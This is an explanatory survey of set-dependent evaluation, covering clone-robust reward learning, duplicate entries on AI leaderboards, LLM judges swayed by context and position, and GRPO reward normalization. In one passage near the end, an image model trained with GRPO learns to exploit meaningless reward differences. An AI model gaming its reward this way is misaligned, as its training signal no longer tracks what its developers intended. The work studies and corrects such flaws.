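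Composition consistency is a stronger condition that rules out this result. It requires a rule to pick the same winner as it would if it first chose between groups of clones and then between the members of the winning group. Here, choosing in two stages would elect Amy. Independence of clones may be enough for a grader to tell whether an agent picked the right kind of supplier, but not whether it picked the better of two similar offers.

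Berker and colleagues find that single transferable vote, the Schulze method and Split Cycle all fail composition consistency. Ranked Pairs with a fixed tie-breaking voter meets it, but treats that voter differently from the others. They also show how to repair any rule that treats candidates alike, by applying it first to the largest groups of clones and then to the groups inside the winning group. The repaired rule can lose other good properties, because a voter who moves a candidate up may change which candidates count as clones. They also find a limit that matters for grading, which is that no rule that ranks all the candidates and treats every voter alike can meet their version of composition consistency for full rankings.

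### Rewards learned from comparisons

Near-duplicates are common in data for training reward models. Language models tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings, so the number of versions of an answer depends partly on how the developer sampled the answers. Halpern and colleagues note that developers can often merge exact copies before training, but that paraphrases are harder to deal with.

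The standard method learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. It gives each response x a reward r(x) and assumes that people prefer x to y with probability

exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

It then finds the rewards that best fit the choices, with a small penalty λ on large rewards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that for every response the solution satisfies

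average win rate in the data = λr(x) + average win rate predicted by the rewards

when each pair counts equally. A response with a higher average win rate therefore always gets a higher reward. Since the average win rate is essentially a Borda count, copies can change the order.

Their counterexample has three responses, here called X, Y and Z, and three groups of people who disagree about them.

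| Response | Win rate against X | Win rate against Y | Win rate against Z | Average | Average with a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Y | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

X starts in first place. Adding an exact copy of Z, the least popular response, puts Y first, because Y usually beats Z and X usually loses to Z. Giving Z and its copy half weight each would put X first again, with 0.53 to Y's 0.50.

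Procaccia and colleagues build this kind of discount into the training method:

1. Represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses, for example by using a language model to convert its text into a list of numbers.
2. Give each response a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Exact copies split their share evenly.
3. Multiply the influence of each comparison by the weights of both responses, and multiply the penalty on each reward by that response's weight.
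4. Find the rewards that best fit the weighted data. Their order follows a weighted average win rate, in which a victory over a response counts in proportion to that response's weight.

They illustrate the weights with three responses at corners of a square, then add a near-duplicate of the one at (1, 1).

| Position of response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
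| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | not present | 0.395 |

The two similar responses now have a combined weight of 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 that one of them had alone, but the new one gets nearly all of it. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticize the method because it can give very different weights to responses that are close together. The weights can also change abruptly: an exact copy at (1, 1) would leave the original with 0.1875, but moving the copy just 0.001 to the left would cut the original's weight to 0.00025. This hardly matters if the two responses are equivalent, but if they aren't, a trivial change of wording can determine which one gets nearly all the weight.

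Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a new response changes the rewards of all existing responses arbitrarily little if it is close enough to one of those responses. The proof assumes enough data to know how often people prefer each response to each other one. It also assumes that people's opinions change smoothly across the space of responses, so everyone must consider two nearby responses nearly equally good.

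They tested the method on descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o-mini wrote with a focus on food, art or romance. The same model played three types of reader with different interests and chose between pairs of descriptions 1,000 times. For a second dataset of the same size, they added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are similar to those about food. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward in the original dataset, but art had the highest in the second. This happened because they had set 70% of the reader population to prefer art to food but only 40% to prefer romance to food, so more descriptions of food meant more wins for art. With the weighted method, the average rewards stayed roughly the same across the two datasets.

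The researchers designed this case to produce a reversal, and they say it doesn't show how often near-duplicates cause trouble in practice. The method also requires choosing a space. Their main test used a cube with up to 1,500 dimensions, and much of that cube probably corresponds to no sensible description of Paris. When they repeated the test with a space closer to the actual descriptions, romance came first in both datasets.

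### Extra entries on model leaderboards

The reversals in that work depend on people disagreeing. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, show that copies can help even when all voters agree on which models are better. They study Arena (formerly LMArena and Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one, and the votes are combined into a ranking. A company that enters the same model twice gets two scores for it, and by chance one will usually be higher.

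Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. There is also a new-competitor effect, since the copy adds votes that can raise or lower every model's score. They prove that the extra chance outweighs this when there are enough models and enough votes per pair, provided that the copied model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard that matters to the company. In the simplest case, n companies each enter one equally good model and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one company enters k copies, its chance rises to

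k / (k + n − 1)

If ten companies each enter one equally good language model in a ranking, each company has a 10% chance of coming first. A company that enters five copies of its model raises its chance to 36%, provided luck affects each copy separately. If the copies shared the same luck, this advantage would disappear. Two identical sections of a class split the credit because each student would do equally well in both, while two copies of a language model collect separate votes, so one can score higher than the other by chance.

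If the grader estimates each copy of supplier A separately, the copies can raise B's measured regret, as with the five equally good suppliers earlier. Only copies that share a single estimate leave regret unchanged.

Hays and colleagues estimated how large the effect could be on Arena by simulating new votes, treating its published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were largest on specialized leaderboards such as coding, which averaged fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and much smaller on the main text leaderboard. Models in the middle gained most because many had similar scores, so a little luck could move them past several others, while the very best and worst models gained almost nothing.

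These are simulations and don't show that companies enter copies for this purpose. But other researchers had already submitted identical models to Arena, and one ranked several places above the other, although their margins of error overlapped.

The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models before it knows their scores. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models the company ranked above it. Suppose two copies of a model score 1,300 and 1,320 by chance. The company keeps the 1,320 only if it ranked that copy first. Otherwise, both copies get 1,300. On average, the company does no better than with a single entry.

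In the simulations, this removed nearly all the benefit of copying, although some models still gained up to about two places from the new-competitor effect. The overall ranking also became more accurate, even when companies made moderate errors in ranking their own models. The method doesn't require Arena to detect copies, which would be difficult because Arena may have no access to a model's internal parameters and a company could alter each copy slightly.

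Companies may still have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. A company with a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one might rank the open model first, so that an unluckily low score for the closed model cannot keep the open one from the top place among open models. Hays and colleagues suggest correcting scores separately on each leaderboard, which removes this incentive but can put the same two models in different orders on different leaderboards. Another version ignores the company's ranking once there are enough votes to separate two models. Neither version stops a company that can add models later from entering one copy after another, ranking the newest first each time, until one gets a high score.

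Arena does not appear to have responded publicly to this proposal. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it welcomed the feedback from an earlier critique and promised to improve the leaderboard.

### Counting each group once

Exact copies are easy to handle because a grader can delete them, and some rating methods ignore them automatically. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Nash averaging, which treats evaluation as a game and rates agents by the game's equilibrium, so adding a clone of an agent doesn't change the ratings. Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that such guarantees can fail if a copy differs even slightly from the original.

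A simple remedy for near-duplicates is to put them in groups and count each group once. If B beats a share s of the options in each of G rival groups, its grade is the average of these shares:

grouped grade = (s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_G) / G

The grader leaves out B's own group, so with four near-duplicates of B on the list, B still beats three of the four other groups (A, C, D and E) and gets 0.75 again. Adding four copies of A or E doesn't change the grade either, because A and its copies count as one loss and E and its copies as one win. Grouping doesn't remove every shift in the grade. If a near-duplicate of A were worth 62, it would fall just below B, so B would beat half of A's group and get 0.875.

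The grader also has to decide how similar two options must be before it groups them. For example, it could measure the straight-line distance between each pair of the five original suppliers, based on their scores on the two criteria, and group any two that are closer than some threshold.

| Threshold | Groups with more than one supplier | B's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | None | 0.75 |
| 25 points | A and C | 0.83 |
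| 30 points | A and C; B and D | 0.75 |
| 35 points | A and C; B, D and E | 0.50 |

B's grade ranges from 0.50 to 0.83 depending on the threshold, even though the suppliers stay the same. At a threshold of 35 points, B shares a group with E, which is 55 points away, because D lies between them. These thresholds are too large for real near-duplicates, but on a long list with many similar options, a small change in the threshold could have the same effect.

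Similarity weights avoid a sharp cut-off by giving an option less influence the closer it is to others. Berriaud and Wattenhofer set out conditions for good weights. For example, similar options should get similar weights, and adding a near-duplicate should have almost no effect on options far from it. They construct weights that meet these conditions when distance is measured in a straight line.

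Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that such weights cannot keep every group's total exactly fixed. Suppose three options lie close together and a fourth lies far away, and each side gets half the total weight. If the three are equally spaced, each gets 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, counting groups within groups gives the third 1/4 and the close pair 1/8 each. These weights stay the same however tightly the three cluster, so nearly identical options can get very different weights. They prefer to treat similar options alike and let a new copy change the weights of its near neighbors.

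All of these methods need a measure of distance, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave that choice to the user. Similarity of wording is a risky measure for decisions. "Inspect B's factory, then sign the contract" and "Sign the contract, then inspect B's factory" contain almost the same words, but only the first lets the company decline to sign if the inspection goes badly. A grader who groups them will leave the better plan out of the comparison when an agent chose the worse one. Comparing the members of the chosen option's group separately, in line with composition consistency, would reveal this mistake.

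Grouping options by their estimated consequences is safer but can remove options that ought to count. If the grade is meant to show how B compares with the market, ten unrelated firms that happen to offer the same price and reliability should each count, unlike ten names for one firm, which should count once.

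## When a judge model sees the options together

In the supplier example, adding suppliers to the list changes B's grades but not its value, which stays at 63. If a judge model supplies the values, they can change too. The model might score B at 63 when it reads B's offer alone, 58 when a much better offer is in the same prompt, and 70 after it has read three bad offers. Although such a score is called absolute, it depends on which other options the judge has read.

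Weak options can change B's grade in two ways, and each needs a different fix. If the judge model sees all the options together, the weak ones can change the score it gives B. Having the judge score each option separately prevents this. Weak options can also change B's percentile grade even when its score stays the same, and replacing the percentile grade with regret prevents that.

### Unrelated items in one prompt

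People often ask a language model to grade many items in one prompt so that they don't pay to repeat the instructions for each item. In *Judged in Company*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested whether this changes the grades. The three tasks, each with 2,000 items, were judging how harmful social media comments were, marking students' short answers, and giving reviews a star rating. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone, then in batches of 25. The researchers divided the items into batches at random three times. They also turned each grade into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an answer was correct.

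One model, for instance, marked a student's answer correct with 97% probability when it graded the answer alone, but only partly correct in two of the three batches.

Any change to a prompt can alter some decisions, so the researchers also measured how many changed when they renamed the items' labels or reworded the instructions. For the five smaller models, the more disruptive of these two changes altered 4.2% to 8.4% of decisions about comments and student answers. Moving the items to new random batches altered many more.

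| Models and tasks | Decisions changed by a new batch | Excess over the largest baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Five models of 4–9 billion parameters, comments and student answers | 11–22% | 6.5–13.3 points |
| Four models of 14–32 billion parameters, same two tasks | 6–15% | 4.2–9.1 points |
| Five models of 4–9 billion parameters, star ratings | 3–4% | 1.4–2.0 points |

Star ratings were the easiest task, and few reviews were close to the line between three and four stars that decided the verdict.

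Moving an item to a new batch changes its position, the order of the other items and which items share the prompt. To separate the effects of these factors, the researchers varied some while holding the others fixed. They assumed that each decision depends on whether a hidden score passes a threshold, then divided up the variance that batches add to this score. The order of the other items accounted for 42% to 69% of this variance, and the item's own position for 9% to 32%. In a larger follow-up, the choice of items in the batch accounted for 11% to 22%.

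When a model grades the twelfth item, it has already read the other items and written eleven verdicts, and both can affect its decision. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with ones from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and replacing only the other items' texts changed 9% to 26%.

Order and position account for most of the effect, but grading each batch in nine orders and taking a majority vote still left 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches, and it required nine times as much grading. Reordering a batch cannot remove the effect of which items are in it. Majority voting is also inefficient because it doesn't account for how close each score was to the threshold.

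Taking a majority vote over different batches doesn't restore the verdicts that a judge model gives when it sees each item alone. Verdicts from a single batch differed from the single-item verdicts on 11% to 20% of decisions, and the majority verdicts from 15 random batches still differed on 8% to 18%. For four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority verdict matched the human label in more than half of the cases where it differed from the single-item verdict, so these differences don't prove that the single-item verdicts were better.

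### Why accuracy hides the changes

A shift in a score changes a decision only if it moves the score across the threshold. If the typical shift doubles, about twice as many scores are close enough to the threshold to cross it, so the number of changed decisions grows in proportion to the size of the shift. Variance grows with the square of that size, so the share of changed decisions grows with the square root of the variance. Small effects on scores therefore look large when measured by changed decisions.

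If scores follow a normal distribution, half of them are above the threshold, and batches account for a share D of their variance, two random batches will disagree on

arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π

of the decisions. A batch effect that accounts for just 1% of the variance changes 4.5% of decisions, and one that accounts for 10% changes 14.4%. Averaging the scores from nine independent batches would cut the variance from batching to a ninth, but it would cut the changed decisions only to about a third.

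Ordinary accuracy checks mostly miss this. The researchers measured the grades' agreement with human labels as the chance that, for example, a randomly chosen hateful comment gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the five smaller models, batching changed this figure by between −0.033 and +0.010, which is small enough to pass most validation tests.

A judge can have the same accuracy in two batches while making different mistakes. If it gets 20 of 100 decisions wrong in each batch, the two sets of decisions match completely when the mistakes are identical and differ on 40 items when none are shared. A judge can also become stricter or more lenient without getting worse at ranking the items. The model Gemma-4 flagged 49% of the comments when it read them individually but 31% in batches, while its agreement with the human labels rose slightly.

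The comments, answers and reviews were independent items rather than rival options for one decision. The experiment shows that unrelated text can affect a verdict, but its rates don't measure how often a judge would change its verdict on suppliers competing for one contract.

Research proposals are closer to that case, since they often compete for the same money. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, asked three commercial models to accept or reject the same 30 proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection but 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also less likely to accept a proposal after accepting the previous one, and each of Claude's three previous verdicts affected its current one.

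### Rival options on one list

When a model compares several options together, changing a third option can reverse the order of the other two. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank three responses to the same request, then replaced one response and checked whether the other two swapped places. The order reversed in 10.5% of cases with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% with the 70-billion-parameter model. When the replaced response was first in the prompt, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency that would have appeared even if the list had not changed.

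A decoy can change both a dominance share and a model's preferences. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) tested this in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters. In one example, a hospital needs a nurse, and clinical decision-making and patient care are equally important. The first candidate has three years' experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, and the second has the reverse. The decoy has two years in clinical decision-making and five in patient care, so only the first candidate dominates it.

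Adding a decoy like this made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the candidate who dominated it in all six occupations tested. It did the same to GPT-4 in five of the six, with a larger average effect. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the choices over every order of the candidates, so the decoy's position cannot explain the result, and the effect persisted when the prompt warned against it. Adding a candidate who was worse than both rivals had little effect. An applicant could exploit the decoy effect by submitting a second, slightly worse résumé under another name.

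Both models are now old, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the strongest models of late 2026. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bösch in which decoys influenced GUI agents' product choices. A more recent experiment on a different kind of model found the opposite effect.

In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. Jev's main task was to sort messages, such as questions from bank customers, into categories. They measured the odds between the right category and the strongest wrong one, then added a third category. Every kind of added category, even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the odds by more than the normal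 variation between runs. The odds typically changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, depending on the kind of category.

Adding a category similar to the wrong answer took probability away from the wrong answer, which raised the odds of the right one by about 10%. A decoy effect would have helped the wrong answer. But categories have no criteria on which one could dominate another, so the result tests the effect of similar options and is only indirect evidence about decoys.

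Longer lists changed the odds more. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the odds typically changed by a factor of 2.8, and on average the change favored the wrong answer. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports a similar test on two versions of an open model, where the odds moved towards the right answer as the list grew. A correction that works for one model could therefore make another worse.

Some apparent changes of opinion come from combining the results of many prompts. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Bakshi, Bose and colleagues asked four judge models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, to pick the best of three answers. When the third answer came from a close relative of the model that wrote the first, rather than from an unrelated model of similar strength, it took votes mainly from the first answer. This raised the second answer's odds against the first by about 10%.

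However, related models tend to do well on the same prompts, so a judge could show such a shift in the totals even if it kept the odds between two answers constant on every prompt. When Bakshi and colleagues compared results within prompts, the average shift fell to about 3% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The shift was still clear for two of the four judges, at about 13% each.

### Comparing two options at a time

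Showing a judge model only two options at a time keeps the other options out of the prompt, but its choices may not be consistent with any single set of values for the options. Suppose the judge compares five suppliers and prefers A to the other four, and B to all but A. Two new suppliers are then added, and the judge prefers both of them to A but prefers B to both of them. A now beats four of its six rivals, so its percentile grade falls from 1.00 to 0.67, while B's rises from 0.75 to 0.83. The rule that adding options cannot make two existing ones swap places on percentile grades holds only if each option has one fixed value.

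*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found such inconsistencies in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model's answers with those of one baseline model. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the inconsistencies appeared on 4.0% of requests when the three models compared differed clearly in quality and on 8.5% when they were similar. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every case.

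The inconsistencies made rankings depend on which model served as the baseline. Against Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o won 68% of comparisons and an older version of GPT-4 won 67%. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o again won 68%, but the older version won 72%. In the tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, models of middling strength worked best as baselines. The strongest model was the worst baseline, and very weak models also gave unreliable rankings.

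Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting one score per model to all the results. This raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. The method doesn't depend on a single baseline, but its scores do depend on which other models are included, and near-duplicates among them can still influence the scores. Adding a model to a table of 100 also takes 100 sets of comparisons instead of one. A variant that picks opponents close to the new model's estimated strength needs about seven.

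These inconsistencies may well matter less than their frequency suggests. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) show that the inconsistencies occur mostly among options of similar quality, where a wrong verdict does little damage to the overall ranking. They conclude that common consistency tests can make a capable judge look bad.

This defense is less convincing when a grader is evaluating one decision. A and B are only two points apart, so a judge could easily put them in the wrong order. That mistake would change regret by at most two points. But if A and B are the only options, it would change the chosen option's percentile and min-max grades from 0 to 1.

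### Together or one at a time

Tripathi and colleagues also compared pairwise judging with scoring each response separately from 1 to 7. Four open models first judged pairs of responses both ways. The researchers then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its factual content. The pairwise verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, while the order of the separate scores flipped in about 9%.

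Pairwise judges also tended to report differences that did not exist. When two responses followed every formatting instruction equally well, scoring them separately gave identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. Pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties.

Frequent ties are a weakness of separate scoring only if it also misses real differences. In another test, an assertive tone barely reduced its ability to detect responses that broke formatting instructions, but sharply reduced the accuracy of pairwise judging. A broken formatting rule is easy to check, however, and the difference between two decent suppliers may be much harder to see without comparing them.

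Rajput and colleagues found that Jev chose the right category more often when it saw all the categories in a list. When they instead asked a separate yes-or-no question about each category and chose the one with the highest probability of a yes, the other options had almost no influence, but accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower. With 128 options, Jev was right 69.3% of the time with separate questions and 84.9% with the list. Several categories can seem to fit a message, and the list probably helps Jev decide which fits best.

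Comparison may also have helped in the Munich experiment. The four larger models separated hateful comments from harmless ones slightly better when they graded them in batches, because they gave many comments the same grade when they read each one alone. A grader may therefore have to choose between a more accurate judgment and one that stays the same when the list changes.

Single-item grading prevents the other options from influencing a score, as long as each prompt contains only the instructions and one option. It doesn't correct the judge's mistakes or its sensitivity to the wording of the instructions. The extra cost can be small, because some providers charge a tenth or less of the normal price for instructions stored from an earlier request.

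Randomizing the order prevents any option from consistently benefiting from its position. This is useful even with strong models. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), GPT-5 chose among three products and was about 31 percentage points less likely to pick a product when it was listed first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that position had less effect on stronger judges, but one of the strongest it tested, MiniMax-M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places.

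Randomizing the order doesn't make an individual verdict reliable. Suppose a judge values supplier A at 65 and supplier B at 63 but adds three points to whichever it reads first. It will always choose the first, so showing both orders gives each supplier one vote and hides the judge's preference for A. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found this pattern when three older models chose paint colors for a child's room. With randomness turned off, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time. Repeating both orders many times with randomness turned on revealed a significant preference in eight of 12 combinations of model and color quality.

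Averaging over random orders also works better for finding the best option than for comparing agents. Li and Ding prove that, under their statistical model of the judge, the best option will get the highest acceptance rate with enough verdicts if it is sufficiently better than the second best. But when two groups are compared, the one with the higher average acceptance rate can have the lower average quality, and collecting more verdicts doesn't correct this.

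The problem can arise even without order effects. In Li and Ding's model, an option at 1 on the quality scale has a 73% chance of acceptance, one at 3 has a 95% chance, and one at −1 has a 27% chance. If one agent makes two choices at 1 and another makes one at 3 and one at −1, both average 1 in quality, but the judge will accept 73% of the first agent's choices and 61% of the second's. They recommend estimating quality and order effects together, then comparing the agents on the quality scale. But the 12-point difference is real if the grader only wants to know how often each agent makes an acceptable choice.

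## What happens when set-dependent grades are used as training rewards

An evaluator who misreads a relative grade may draw the wrong conclusion about a decision. If a developer uses the grade as a reward to train a model, distortions in the grade can also change how the model behaves.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training language models to reason, turns every reward into a relative grade. It works in four steps:

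1. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight.
2. A checker or a reward model gives each response a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. The trainer adjusts the model to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

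A response's advantage is the standard score of its reward within its group. If three of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct response gets an advantage of 1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77. QRPO instead compares responses with ones that the model wrote before training.

### Why subtracting the group mean is usually harmless

A response's advantage depends on the others in its group. Without the division, a correct response gets 0.875 if the other seven are wrong and 0 if they are all correct. The standard defense of this level shift in a training reward is that it cancels out on average.

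A model's probabilities for all possible responses add up to 1, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely. If a trainer adds the same number to every response's reward, its effects on the probabilities therefore cancel on average. This also holds if the number varies from group to group, as long as it doesn't depend on the response being rewarded. When each reward depends only on its own response, the mean reward of the other responses meets this condition, so subtracting it makes training less noisy without changing the expected update.

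GRPO's group mean also includes the response's own reward. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this changes only the size of the update. In a group of G responses,

reward − group mean = ((G − 1)/G) × (reward − mean of the others)

With eight responses, the factor is 7/8 for every response, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

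### Problems that are very easy or very hard

If all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When the model solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is less than 1% at p = 0.5 but 66% at p = 0.05 or 0.95. On Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that the model would learn nothing from 44% of groups of eight. The problem can get worse as a model improves. In an experiment in *PAPO* (2026), the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training.

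Some trainers discard these groups. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, show that the advantages in the remaining groups are then biased by difficulty. They compare each advantage with an ideal one, which subtracts the model's true success rate on the problem instead of the group mean. With groups of eight and no division by the standard deviation, the averages are as follows:

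| Model's success rate | Response | Ideal advantage | Average in the groups kept | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Correct | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 10% | Wrong | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| 90% | Correct | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 90% | Wrong | −0.90 | −0.79 | −0.79 |

In the groups that are kept, correct answers to hard problems get too little credit, and wrong answers to easy problems get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

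However, the averages over all groups are 7/8 of the ideal in every row, as the standard defense predicts. The discarded groups had advantages of zero, so discarding them doesn't change the average direction of training. Resampling the same problem until the answers differed would change it, because that would give extra weight to very easy and very hard problems. Yang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result applies only to the groups kept.

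One proposed remedy gives more weight to correct answers on problems that are harder than usual for the model, and to wrong answers on easier ones. It raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7. This doesn't show that the bias had lowered the model's score, since emphasizing hard problems might help even without the bias.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

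Subtracting the mean leaves the goal of training unchanged, but dividing by the standard deviation doesn't. For rewards of 0 and 1 with k correct responses out of G, the standard deviation is

√(k(G − k)) / G

Bay and Yearick prove that the size of the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards when the rewards are divided by that standard deviation, and to its square when they are not. In a group of eight responses, the standard deviation is 0.50 when half are correct and 0.33 when only one is. The evenly split group therefore counts 2.3 times as much as the other without the division and 1.5 times as much with it.

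The division thus gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems. On Big-Math, it would raise their share of the training signal from 13.9% to 24.7%. A developer who cares most about hard problems may welcome this, but choosing the weights deliberately would be better.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation in a mixed group of eight varies by a factor of only 1.51. With fractional rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny differences into large ones. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found this when they trained models to answer requests for film recommendations on Reddit. One reward they considered was the share of people replying to a request who suggested the same film as the model. If one of eight responses names a film that one of 40 people suggested, and the others name films that nobody did, the first response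 gets a reward of 0.025 and the others get 0. The first response's advantage is then 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had suggested the film.

One of Li and colleagues' training runs with this reward diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained successfully once they controlled the length of its lists, so they describe the problem as a worst case rather than a typical one. They preferred a reward of 1 for any film that at least one person had suggested, because its standard deviation can't become very small.

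*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a similar problem in image generation. A reward model may give similar images almost the same score, and the division turns these small gaps into large advantages, so the image model learns to exploit meaningless differences. Reducing the weight of a misleading reward may not help. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents got a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed, the bonus could account for most of the difference in their rewards, and the division then largely cancelled the effect of its weight. Training collapsed at every weight tested over a tenfold range.

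### Adding failures to a perfect group

When all eight responses are correct, a trainer can make the advantages positive by padding the group with imaginary failures. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested this. With G correct responses and k added rewards of zero, the mean is G/(G + k), so each correct response is k/(G + k) above it. Dividing by the standard deviation, calculated with one less than the number of rewards in the denominator, gives each correct response an advantage of

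√(k(G + k − 1) / (G(G + k)))

If a group has eight correct responses, adding one failure gives each correct response an advantage of 0.33, while adding eight failures instead gives each 0.97. This resembles adding worthless suppliers to B's list, except that a percentile grade can't exceed 1 and the advantage has no upper limit.

They trained two models on problems that each had solved eight times out of eight, then averaged their scores on eight benchmarks:

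| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| GRPO with 1 added zero | not tested | 36.6 |
| GRPO with 2 added zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| GRPO with 3 added zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| GRPO with 8 added zeros | not tested | 32.4 |
| GRPO with wrong solutions written by the model | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Padding helped the smaller model slightly but hurt the larger one, which scored lower with two or eight added zeros than with no training. Chance probably explains some of the differences, since two zeros did worse than three on both models.

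An added zero has no response attached to it, so it doesn't show the model a mistake to avoid. Every correct response gets the same positive advantage, whatever the quality of its reasoning. If the model always solves a problem, the updates from these equal advantages cancel on average, and making them larger mainly adds noise.

Real failures worked better, and in the most successful version the model deliberately wrote two wrong solutions for each group of eight. Replacing only the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one lowered the scores to 27.7 and 33.4, probably because training then penalized sound reasoning. A weak alternative can therefore help training, but only if the model can learn something from it.

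### When one response affects another's reward

The standard argument for using the group mean fails if a response can change the rewards of other responses in its group. Developers use such group-dependent rewards to keep a model's answers varied, for example by adding a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyze this case in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*.

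For a response y in a group of K, let own(y) be its own expected reward and ext(y) the total expected reward of the other K − 1 responses when y is in the group. GRPO subtracts the mean of the others' rewards, so on average it credits y with

own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)

up to a constant factor. With ordinary rewards, ext(y) is the same whatever y is, so it cancels out. When it varies, GRPO favors responses that lower their groupmates' rewards. To maximize the group's total reward, training would have to credit y with own(y) + ext(y) instead.

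Suppose a group has two responses, each with a quality of 0.8, and the bonus triples their rewards if they differ. Different responses get 2.4 each, and identical ones get 0.8 each. The two rewards are equal in either case, so every advantage is zero and the bonus doesn't encourage the model to vary its answers. With larger groups, the bonus has some effect, but less than half of what the developer intended.

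Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the answers people gave in different countries. A 9-billion-parameter model answered as a random adult from a given country, with the aim of matching that country's distribution of answers. The reward for each answer was twice the share of people in that country who gave it, minus the share of the other answers in its group that were the same.

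If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, then in a pair of different answers, yes earns 1.2 and no earns 0.8. Identical answers tie. Yes therefore wins every pair that isn't a tie, and the model eventually says yes every time. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the model would settle at 80% yes with groups of four and 73% with groups of eight, and no group size would bring it below 70%.

They measured the error as the squared distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one. The error was 0.197 before training.

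| Method | Two responses | Four responses | Eight responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

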